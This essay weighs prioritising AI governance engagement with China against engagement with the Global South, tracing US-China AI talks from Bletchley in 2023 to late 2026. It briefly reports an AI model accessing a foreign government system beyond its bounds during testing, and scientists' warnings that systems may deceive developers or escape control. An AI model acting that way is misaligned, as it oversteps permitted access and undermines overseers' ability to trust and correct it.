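# AI governance engagement with China, and the case for ranking it above the Global South

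## What the choice between China and the Global South is about

AI governance is the work of shaping the norms, laws and institutions under which people build and use artificial intelligence. Some of this work is international, because a model trained in one country can do damage in another, and a government that slows its own companies for safety will want to know what its rivals are doing. People who do the international work have limited time and money, so they have to decide which foreign governments, companies and scientists to approach first.

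People who worry most about the worst outcomes from AI often favor putting engagement with China first. No other country comes as close to the United States in building the most capable systems, so an understanding between the two might address much of the danger. Critics reply that this leaves out most of humanity, and that developing countries will have more influence over AI than their present share of the industry suggests. Others think the United States should concentrate on staying ahead of China and be wary of talking to it at all.

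Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes serious harm on a global scale, whether through misuse, accident, war or loss of human control. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) uses a similar definition, adopted from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. This definition excludes harms such as a biased hiring algorithm or a wave of job losses in one country, though these may be very bad.

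"Global South" is the loosest of the terms. It covers the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. China counts itself among them, but a comparison between the two has to exclude it. Writers differ on which other countries belong. Abungu and colleagues include Singapore, which is richer than most of Europe, while Adan and colleagues, in *Voice and Access in AI*, prefer "Global AI Majority" and add parts of Eastern Europe. A report from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai warns against expecting a single bloc in the near term, since these countries differ too much in capability, technological dependence and the regulation they want. "Engaging the Global South" can therefore mean negotiating with India or training officials in a Pacific island state, and an argument that works for one may fail for the other. India and Brazil are also middle powers, countries with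 real diplomatic or economic weight that do not lead in frontier AI, but that category also includes countries outside the Global South, such as Canada.

### Who is choosing, and what is scarce

Nobody hands out international engagement from a single budget. Several kinds of actor face the choice, and each runs short of something different.

For governments, the scarce resource is the attention of leaders and of the few officials who understand AI. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison, called for AI talks that would use one of the scarcest diplomatic resources, a private conversation between Presidents Biden and Xi, around a regional summit in San Francisco.

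Summit hosts can invite only a limited number of countries. In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Adan gives three reasons rich countries like small forums: a smaller and more similar group agrees faster, only a few countries make the leading systems, and rules that those few agree on can spread to others later. Few Global South countries belonged to the forums of the time. By Adan's count, four of the 38 members of the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, are usually considered Global South countries, as are five of the 29 members of the Global Partnership on AI.

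Foundations have money but lack staff. The American funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expected to grant about $1 billion in 2026 to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology. In its hiring notice for that year, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, it said its biggest constraint was a lack of staff, with each grantmaker responsible for an average of more than $10 million a year.

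Researchers choosing between China and the Global South are deciding how to spend their limited working years. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good, estimates in *Experience with an emerging power (especially China)* that an English speaker needs around 18 months of full-time study to learn Chinese, compared with six months for a Western European language, and probably a year or more of living in the country. Spending time in China may also rule out some government jobs in the West. A researcher who specialises in China cannot easily become an India specialist later.

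The trade-off is therefore greater for people than for money. Leicht similarly argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that the AI safety movement, the loose community working to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, has too few capable staff to simply add new kinds of work to its existing work. But a ranking only settles where the next person or grant should go. A funder can rank China first and still spend a good deal in Nairobi or Brasília, particularly if the people it pays there would never have worked on China.

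Scarcity also depends on the kind of talks. Official dialogue, or Track 1, takes place between governments. Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, brings together scientists, former officials and think tanks; when serving officials sit in, diplomats call it Track 1.5. Kissinger and Allison wanted Track 2 talks to inform official ones through an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists whom their governments would not formally endorse. Foundations cannot convene presidents, but they can pay for meetings of scientists, and much of what private donors mean by "engaging China" is paying for such meetings.

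### Three tests for ranking causes

Much of the thinking about these priorities comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Its members usually rank causes by importance (how much good solving the problem would do), tractability (how much of the problem extra effort would solve) and neglectedness (how little effort the problem already gets). Open Philanthropy said it had chosen its focus areas on these grounds.

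The tests combine by multiplication. The good that one more person does equals the good from solving 1% of the problem, times the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in effort would solve, times the percentage by which one more person increases the effort. A low score on any factor lowers the product, and the last factor shrinks as more people join the field.

Advocates of either priority can argue that it is neglected. 80,000 Hours guessed in its career review *China-related AI safety and governance*, first written around 2021 and updated since, that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance and that less than a tenth of them, or under 100 people, were trying to improve coordination between China and the West. A Nigerian organiser writes in *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People* that Africa has no more than about ten people working on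 AI safety, most of whom fit it around other jobs and have almost no funding.

Suppose 100 people work on China and 10 work in Africa. One more person then adds 1% to the effort on China and 10% to the effort in Africa, so China ranks higher only if its importance multiplied by its tractability is more than ten times Africa's. The tenfold figure is unreliable, because both counts are guesses, the one for China is old, and the two groups do somewhat different work. The conclusion that neglectedness does not favour China is more secure. 80,000 Hours also says it is "highly uncertain" about how tractable coordination with China is, so the case for putting China first has to rest mainly on China being much more important.

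If only two countries could build a system capable of causing a global catastrophe, AI governance work in other countries might change very little, even if few people were doing it. A good part of the dispute depends on whether only two countries could, which is a factual question.

### Reducing risk and being fair

Used this way, the three tests measure engagement by the catastrophe it prevents. Many people want more attention for the Global South partly because they think those who will live with the effects of AI should have a say in how others build and regulate it.

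The risk question is which engagement would do most to lower the chance of a global catastrophe. The fairness question is separate, and asks what the countries that make AI, and the bodies that write its rules, owe everybody else. Adan treats them separately. Most of her reasons for inclusion are practical, such as winning countries' cooperation before they need to enforce anything, but one is purely ethical. If a company in a leading country releases a system that is good at producing misinformation, people can use it to mislead voters anywhere, so voters everywhere have a stake in the rules. *The prerequisite for AI global governance* argues more bluntly that a handful of actors hold the power of AI while billions of people have no meaningful part in decisions that shape their lives.

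The China-first view is only about how best to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Even if an hour spent in Beijing reduces that risk more than an hour spent anywhere else, Kenya's government could still have a claim to be heard on AI systems that Kenyans use every day. Equally, 1.4 billion Africans have little voice in AI governance, and that is a serious complaint, but it isn't by itself evidence that giving them a voice would make a catastrophe less likely.

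Writers do not always say when they move from one question to the other. In the essay, the Nigerian organiser argues that AI models learn their values from mostly Western annotators and texts, and so misread mental distress in West Africa. This is, as the organiser says, an alignment problem, meaning a failure to make AI act on human values, but the argument rests largely on fairness. The organiser also argues that weak institutions let human oversight of AI erode until the damage is catastrophic. That argument is about risk, and it depends on evidence about how catastrophes start.

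Abungu and colleagues challenge the China-first view on grounds of catastrophic risk alone, not fairness. They grant that governance in the Global South also matters for preparing communities there and preventing local harms, but set those reasons aside. Their argument is therefore a more direct challenge to the China-first view than one based on fairness.

The distinction also appears in diplomacy. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), India and many other Global South countries judge AI governance by who gets access to frontier models and on what terms, while the major powers are starting to agree about the most catastrophic risks. A host who invites these governments to discuss catastrophe can expect them to talk about access. Hearing them out will slow the meeting, but it won't take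 up any Mandarin speakers' time.

### Where the ranking came from

Career advice was an early source of the habit of ranking China near the top. In February 2018, Benjamin Todd and Brian Tse published the 80,000 Hours guide *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, which has since been revised. They thought China was probably the most important country for advanced AI after the United States and Britain, and they included Britain only because the AI company DeepMind was based in London. They wanted 10 to 20 people in the effective altruism community to gain real expertise on China within a few years. They advised against trying to build a movement there, because it could go wrong irreversibly, and preferred a few strong ties with Chinese experts.

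Todd and Tse compared China with Russia and India. In their view, Russia had a weaker technology industry and a smaller economy than China. India was much less likely to lead in new technologies, and because many Indians speak English, plenty of people could already fill the gap in understanding. They called both countries under-explored but left them off their list of priority careers.

This ranking of countries is for someone choosing what to specialise in, so it is narrower than a ranking of diplomatic priorities. For example, the remark about English is a reason for fewer outsiders to train as India specialists, but it has no bearing on how much India matters. If anything, it suggests that engaging India would be easy.

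The later 80,000 Hours review focused on AI and described US-China relations on AI as possibly among the most important parts of the whole relationship. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had a similar emphasis. It was planning to give more than $100 million a year to AI governance, and when it advertised for staff, it listed policy in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China among the specialisms that particularly interested it.

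Abungu and colleagues cited that advertisement as an example of a wider pattern, in which most research on governing AI to avoid catastrophe dealt with the United States, China and Europe. They inferred an unstated assumption that Global South countries could play only "a marginal role", and they argued against it using data centres, human feedback work, open models and multilateral diplomacy. The advertisement is slightly weaker evidence than their footnote suggests, because Open Philanthropy called its list "non-exhaustive" and included a specialism in international governance that aimed for "broad, and multilateral" arrangements. Still, China was the only non-Western country it named.

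People working in poorer countries ran into this assumption. *Thoughts about AI safety field-building in LMIC* (low- and middle-income countries), written by a Brazilian organiser in 2023, recalls that such work felt low-stakes while money was plentiful, partly because most of these countries had no clear way to take part in anything to do with the most advanced AI. Many of the projects slowed, froze or shut down after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a large donor, collapsed in November 2022. This is one person's impression, based on running a project in Brazil and on dozens of conversations, but it is what one would expect if funders regarded the work as an experiment. *Two ways non-U.S. folks can contribute to AI going well* describes frequent questions from people abroad about what is left for them to do when most of the laboratories are in the United States, China and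 Britain.

It is hard to find a published argument that ranks China above the Global South as a whole. The nearest is the 80,000 Hours article on emerging powers, updated in 2026, which places China above India, Brazil and Russia for its likely role in shaping technology. It treats Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as more promising because of their capital and energy, but still far below China, "which has its own frontier models". Kissinger and Allison proposed that the "two AI superpowers" talk immediately, that countries with advanced AI programmes begin formal negotiations, and that a global order could come later. Leicht provides part of the reasoning for putting China first, since he argues that only two great powers are developing advanced AI and that middle powers cannot steer them. However, he concludes that safety advocates in middle powers should help their own countries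 withstand AI's effects, which does not support prioritising engagement with China.

Hiring still puts China first. In its 2026 round, Coefficient Giving sought a China specialist, fluent in Mandarin, to support Chinese work on AI safety and useful cooperation with the West. Its AI governance team advertised no similar post for India, Africa or Latin America, although its generalist grantmakers could fund work there. The China-first view has thus shaped jobs and grants without anyone having to defend it at length. The best case for it has to be pieced together from career guides, arms-control essays and its critics' replies.

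### Three positions

The China-first view is that work on catastrophic AI risk should engage China before the Global South, because the danger comes chiefly from the two leading powers. Former US national security adviser Sullivan argues in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that neither can safely race ahead without engaging the other. The Global South view is that developing countries deserve equal or higher priority, because AI capabilities spread and, as Adan argues, rules that leave out most of the world will probably fail in the end. The competition-first view is that keeping the US lead matters more than talks, which may endanger it. President Trump, quoted in NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), said that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". Dodge and Hochberg (2026) maintain that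 Beijing wants arms control on AI because it intends to cheat.

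## US-China contacts on AI from 2023 to December 2026

The US and Chinese governments have held two publicly known rounds of official talks on the risks of AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Their presidents have also discussed the subject at five or more meetings since November 2023. The two sides mostly agreed to keep talking, whether by opening a dialogue, reopening it, or setting up a line for emergencies. The main exceptions are two understandings about keeping humans in charge of weapons, and the evidence for one of them is a single American official's statement to a television channel. This record is the most direct evidence of how tractable coordination with China is.

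### Bletchley and Woodside, 2023

The first occasion for contact was the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Britain invited China against the wishes of several Conservative politicians, including former prime minister Liz Truss. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, and the United States sent Vice-President Kamala Harris and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The British hosts wanted governments to recognise the dangers of frontier models, while Wu insisted that countries of every size have an equal right to develop and use AI.

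China and the United States endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and promised cooperation in identifying the risks, but it imposed no specific obligations. On the second day of the summit, Britain left China out of a smaller session that was partly about testing models before release.

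Two weeks later, on 15 November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, during the regional summit in San Francisco, as Kissinger and Allison had urged. Biden mainly wanted to restore contact between the two militaries and get Chinese help against fentanyl. Xi complained about export controls. The two leaders agreed that their governments would hold talks about the risks of advanced AI systems. They made no pledge that day to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons, although press reports had predicted one.

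### Geneva, May 2024

The talks promised at Woodside took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

Judging by Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter post that looks back at the Geneva meeting, the American delegates were security and foreign-policy officials who worked on AI. A department that manages relations with Washington led the Chinese side, supported by the science and industry ministries, the planning commission and the internet regulator. The agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance did not lead. People often describe Geneva as a meeting between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats who wanted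 relief from export controls, which is roughly right, although the American experts were not laboratory scientists and the Chinese side included more than diplomats.

The two teams therefore had different aims. The Americans wanted to talk about safety and misuse of AI, including misuse by China. The Chinese objected strongly to US pressure on their AI industry, including the chip controls. Geopolitechs compares Beijing's approach to its past climate talks with Washington, which served partly to support the wider relationship. An American official who wanted to discuss model testing would have got little from a counterpart sent for that purpose, and the Chinese diplomats had no reason to expect concessions on chips from a team sent to discuss safety.

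The Geneva talks produced no joint statement, project or rules. Afterwards the American side called them "candid and constructive", the Chinese side described them in similarly polite terms, and both wanted to continue. China wanted global rules for AI to be made mainly through the United Nations, but the United States did not endorse that.

The two countries cooperated more easily in the UN General Assembly, on non-binding resolutions that required neither to give up much. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. In July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries use and govern AI by providing computing, training, data and expertise.

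### Lima, and the gap after Geneva

Biden met Xi for the last time as president in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. The White House said the two sides had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was effectively the first time US and Chinese leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not decide on nuclear strikes by itself.

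China made the new commitment in the Lima statement, since the United States, Britain and France had already made similar declarations, and earlier that year an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match them. Neither government gave up much, as there was no sign that either wanted to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The promise covers that decision but not the systems that detect an attack or advise a leader in the minutes beforehand. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese specialist on the subject at Tsinghua University, regards a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications as unrealistic. The statement does not let either side inspect the other's arrangements, so nobody outside can tell whether they keep to it.

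The May 2024 meeting in Geneva may have helped bring about the Lima statement without being its cause. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from a newsletter on AI safety in China, credits the meeting with producing the statement. The order of events fits, and six months is a reasonable time for two bureaucracies to agree on one sentence. But the Americans had been pressing the same request elsewhere, and the public accounts of Geneva record no progress on it.

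The two governments had agreed to hold a second round of talks, but it did not take place under the Biden administration. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, many people expected him to revive the talks. According to Geopolitechs, his administration was lukewarm, and the two countries' dealings on AI came to be about chips and computing power. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 and agreed to a trade truce that did not include an AI dialogue.

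Officials did not meet again until September 2026, 28 months after Geneva. Writers usually call this a two-year gap, which is the time from Geneva to the May 2026 agreement to resume talks.

### New models and the Beijing summit, May 2026

Chinese experts asked for talks before the American government showed much interest. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for reviving the official dialogue. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

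New American models then gave Washington its own reason to engage. People on both sides mentioned Anthropic's Mythos, which was unusually good at finding exploitable weaknesses in software. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Mythos was a sudden jump in capability and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, used Mythos as its example of fast-rising risk in an essay dated 13 May, the day the Beijing summit began.

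Mythos was only part of the reason the dialogue restarted. Trump was going to Beijing anyway, on what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes as the first visit by a US president since 2017, and both leaders wanted results to announce. The model is a better explanation for why AI risk was among those results and why the Americans framed the problem as they did.

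Bessent set out a narrow aim for the talks, which was to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminal hackers. That suited an administration intent on staying ahead, because it didn't require either country to slow down. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested something wider, a "race to the top" on safety in which both countries check the brakes before setting off.

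The narrow aim of keeping capable models from criminals is also less neutral than it sounds. A rule with that aim would first affect the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and many Chinese companies release such models. In the week of the summit, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned against using AI security as an all-purpose excuse for restricting open-source models and scientific exchange.

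Trump and Xi met in Beijing from 13 to 15 May and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments on AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced this on 19 May in answer to a reporter's question. The White House had not formally announced it when Geopolitechs reported the news, though Bessent counted the AI talks among the three most important achievements of the trip. Asked on Fox News about guardrails, Trump said he wanted some, but that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing".

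Bessent thought the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former US officials were still making the case for talks in July, arguing that they would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument appealed to US self-interest and was addressed to people who suspected talks were a favour to China. Chinese commentators, by contrast, said the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared losing the race, particularly after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai that month (Asia Times, 2026).

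### New York and Washington, September 2026

The second round took place in New York on 19 and 20 September, just before Xi's state visit. Bessent met He Lifeng, China's vice-premier for economic affairs, as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. Shortly beforehand, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that the United States was willing to discuss shared AI risks. Economic officials from both countries then discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Bessent focused on setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

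China's Commerce Ministry, as quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), called this the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". That wording is consistent with the two governments having already held AI talks in Geneva in 2024. Responsibility for the talks had since moved from the National Security Council and the State Department to the Treasury on the US side, and from the foreign ministry to the officials who run trade negotiations on the Chinese side.

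That arrangement has some advantages. The trade channel meets regularly, its leaders report directly to the two presidents, and it has survived several rounds of tariffs. But trade negotiators know little about model evaluations and always have other issues to bargain over. If the tariff truce fails, the AI talks could end too. At the New York meeting, negotiators discussed AI in the same weekend as tariff cuts, two new councils for trade and investment, and the truce itself. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that people on the Chinese negotiating side later said time had been very short and the two countries had left the specifics for November.

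Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, an Institute for Security and Technology article, that the presidents had finished their summit without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line. In a fact sheet published late that night, the White House said the two governments had set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. China published its own version the next day.

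### How the American and Chinese texts compare

Neither government has published a joint document on AI signed by the presidents. The published record is a few sentences in each government's summary of the visit, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints one after the other. The two passages match closely enough to suggest that officials negotiated the wording. Both give the purpose of the dialogue as to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and describe the incident line as a "bilateral communication channel".

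The most visible difference is the forum's name. The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use that term. The Chinese text calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and mentions no agreement on the term. The scope is probably the same, since the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but the difference in names suggests that the two sides have not spent long on definitions.

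A smaller difference is the timing of the next meeting. The White House expected it "by November 2026", while China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) put it "in November 2026". An October meeting would have fit Washington's wording but not Beijing's. Under either wording, the deadline had passed by the end of November.

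AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. Below the list is a separate promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", which may matter as much in a crisis as the AI item. If an autonomous weapon malfunctioned near Taiwan, commanders would presumably want to use a military line rather than one run by finance officials, but nothing published explains how the two lines would work together.

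Neither government explained in any detail what the incident channel was for. Berkowitz noted at once that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. As of 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the line, what would count as reportable or what should happen after an alert. From the Chinese side, Yuyuan Tantian listed almost the same gaps and also asked what would happen if a government failed to report.

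One case shows that the published wording leaves the threshold for telling Beijing about an incident open to interpretation. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. An American official could defend telling Beijing at once, because an American model had acted outside its bounds on a foreign government's system, or never telling it, because the model did no known harm and China was not involved.

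### Bessent's agenda and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account so far of what the dialogue should do. He wanted the two countries to keep competing and to work together to reduce risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Either government would also be able to alert the other directly to a serious incident.

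This agenda is wider than the one he had in May, and closer to what Chinese experts had asked for. An exchange on testing methods would be the first technical work in the record. But the agenda was only what the American side expected, and EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary had not listed those subjects. Trump was less keen. At the White House in September, he had agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

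Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year on 19 November, talking for about an hour during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, still described the meeting as warm. In Geneva, much of what China said had been about the chip controls. In 2026 the leaders kept discussing AI risk while the controls got stricter, which suggests that Beijing no longer treats easing them as a condition for talks.

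The American and Chinese accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed on AI differ. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed guardrails were a good thing, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in Russian in *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026) that Xi urged both countries to step up coordination, prevent AI risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. The Xinhua sentence reporting this doesn't mention weapons or describe an agreement.

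On 20 November, after returning to Washington, Bessent went much further, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He called this one of the major achievements of the trip. If he was right, the agreement goes well beyond the one in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons.

It is hard to know what the commitment would be, though. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing it in three ways in the interview: humans should be involved in "any military decisions", AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and no major operation should be "launched" without a human being involved. If a general ordered a drone swarm into battle and the drones then chose their own targets, that would satisfy the third version but break the first. Officials would have to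 choose one version before either army could know what it had promised, and neither government has published a text that does so.

On the day they met, Trump and Xi also joined Vladimir Putin in declaring that nuclear war must never be fought. The three promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. Sun had proposed in May that China and the United States extend the Lima understanding to other nuclear powers, including Russia. The Shenzhen summit was an obvious opportunity to do so, but Reuters's account of the declaration does not mention AI.

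### The exchange due in November

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the November exchange took place. The governments had still not named a date on 17 November. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit ended, a photo caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still described the next round as set for that month. Caixin's editors evidently did not count the presidents' hour together at the summit as the exchange.

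The exchange was most likely delayed. A caption is weak evidence, and officials can meet privately, but both governments publicised the September talks. Bessent almost immediately called them "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026), and China's Commerce Ministry briefed journalists within the week. Both governments had reasons to publicise another round.

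Similarly, the incident channel remains a plan on the public evidence. The two governments agreed to set it up, and Bessent was still describing it in those terms in November. Nobody has reported a test message, a named office or a real alert. A working line could still exist, since governments do not publicize all their emergency contacts.

Trump and Xi should have another chance to discuss AI in mid-December, when they expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade may crowd AI out again, because the two sides still have to finish the tariff cuts they have negotiated and their truce expires on 10 January 2027.

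### Scientists and think tanks

Unofficial (Track 2) contacts began before the official ones and continued after those stopped. The best-known contacts between scientists are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior researchers from China and the West. The first meeting took place near Oxford in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. At the third, in Venice that September, participants called for governments to prepare together for AI emergencies.

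The fourth took place in Shanghai in July 2025, in the middle of the official gap. The signatories of its statement included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks based in Canada, and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist. They warned that advanced systems might escape human control and cited signs that some already deceived their developers. They called for developers to be required to show that a model is safe before deploying it, for countries to agree on red lines that others can verify, and for governments and companies to fund research into systems that are safe by design.

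Contacts also run through think tanks and companies. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian firm Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023, with the knowledge of the American, British and Chinese governments.

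These dialogues may have influenced the two governments, since the people involved have access to them. Fu, who helped lead the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, had been a vice-minister. Kissinger, who wanted scientists to advise the official talks, saw Xi in Beijing four months before Woodside. Yuyuan Tantian drew on conversations with core participants in Track 2 talks and with the Chinese negotiating side when it set out what the November exchange should cover.

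Some ideas have also appeared in unofficial circles before governments adopted them. On 12 May 2026, four months before the Washington summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua proposed technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety and communication mechanisms for AI incidents. She thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and wanted narrow work on risks that both countries clearly share. The governments agreed on an incident channel in September, and by November Bessent was talking about exchanging test methods. Scientists' work has also reached a think tank close to the Chinese state, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, whose essay relied on the International AI Safety Report. That scientific assessment grew out of Bletchley, and its chair, Yoshua Bengio, is also a founder of the scientists' dialogues.

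None of this proves influence. Rival powers have had emergency lines since the Washington-Moscow hotline of 1963, so American officials could have thought of one without a Tsinghua scholar's suggestion. The United States was already testing models before release when the Shanghai statement asked for something similar. Proof would be an official crediting a particular meeting, or a government text borrowing an unusual phrase from one, and no public example of either stands out.

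The timing also counts against any strong claim that unofficial meetings brought about the official talks. Scientists and scholars, some of them famous, kept meeting throughout 2024 and 2025 and produced detailed proposals, but the official dialogue stayed closed. It reopened when the two presidents wanted a better relationship and a new model had alarmed the US Treasury. Unofficial meetings more plausibly play a modest role, supplying ideas and contacts that officials can use once their leaders decide to talk. Prepared material would be useful at a meeting like the September round, where negotiators ran out of time for specifics. It would have been much less useful in 2025, when there were no official negotiations.

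### What the two governments have promised

None of the commitments below is legally binding, and several are too vague for an outsider to say whether a government has kept them.

| Date and place | Commitment | Form | Carried out by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023, Bletchley | Cooperate in identifying the risks of frontier AI | Non-binding declaration by 28 countries and the EU | Partly: more summits and an international scientific report followed |
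| 15 November 2023, Woodside | Hold government talks on AI risk and safety | Non-binding; leaders' understanding | Yes, once, in Geneva in May 2024 |
| 2024, after Geneva | Hold a second round of talks | Non-binding; agreement between officials | Not under Biden; talks resumed in September 2026 under a new arrangement |
| November 2024, Lima | "Maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Non-binding; leaders' statement | Impossible to check from outside; no means of verification |
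| 13–15 May 2026, Beijing | Launch a government dialogue on AI | Non-binding; announced by China, confirmed informally by US officials | Yes: first talks in New York in September 2026 |
| 23–25 September 2026, Washington | Hold the next exchange "by" (US text) or "in" (Chinese text) November 2026 | Non-binding; parallel summaries | No public sign that it took place |
| 23–25 September 2026, Washington | Establish a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents | Non-binding; parallel summaries | No public sign that it is working |
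| 23–25 September 2026, Washington | Conclude a military memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" | Non-binding promise, in the Chinese summary | Still to be concluded when China announced it; not specific to AI |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Non-binding; reported by Bessent, no published text | Impossible to check; the wording is unsettled |

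## The case for putting China first

The case for putting China first is based on who creates the danger rather than on diplomatic results, since American and Chinese officials have held two rounds of AI talks in three years and agreed on little. Proponents argue that catastrophic risk comes mainly from the two countries that build frontier AI, that caution in one does less good if the other races ahead, that two governments can negotiate faster than nearly two hundred, and that very few people work on the problem. Each claim has its own premises, so a reader can accept some and reject others.

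### Where the danger comes from

The United States and China build the most advanced AI systems, and each regards AI as critical to its rivalry with the other. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, starts from this observation. A new model that can design a pathogen or evade its operators' control will probably be a frontier model, and therefore American or Chinese. Getting both countries to test for such abilities would also protect people in countries that never joined the talks.

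In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think only well-resourced states with AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories could be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. This is a reason to expect few builders. Countries far behind may also have less reason to take risks. In the model of technology races in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard with little capability does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

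*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace people at most mental work. People who dismissed safety concerns ran several of them. The survey is weak evidence against the two-country premise today, because a programme can exist without the computing power to build anything dangerous. It would matter much more if powerful systems became cheap to build.

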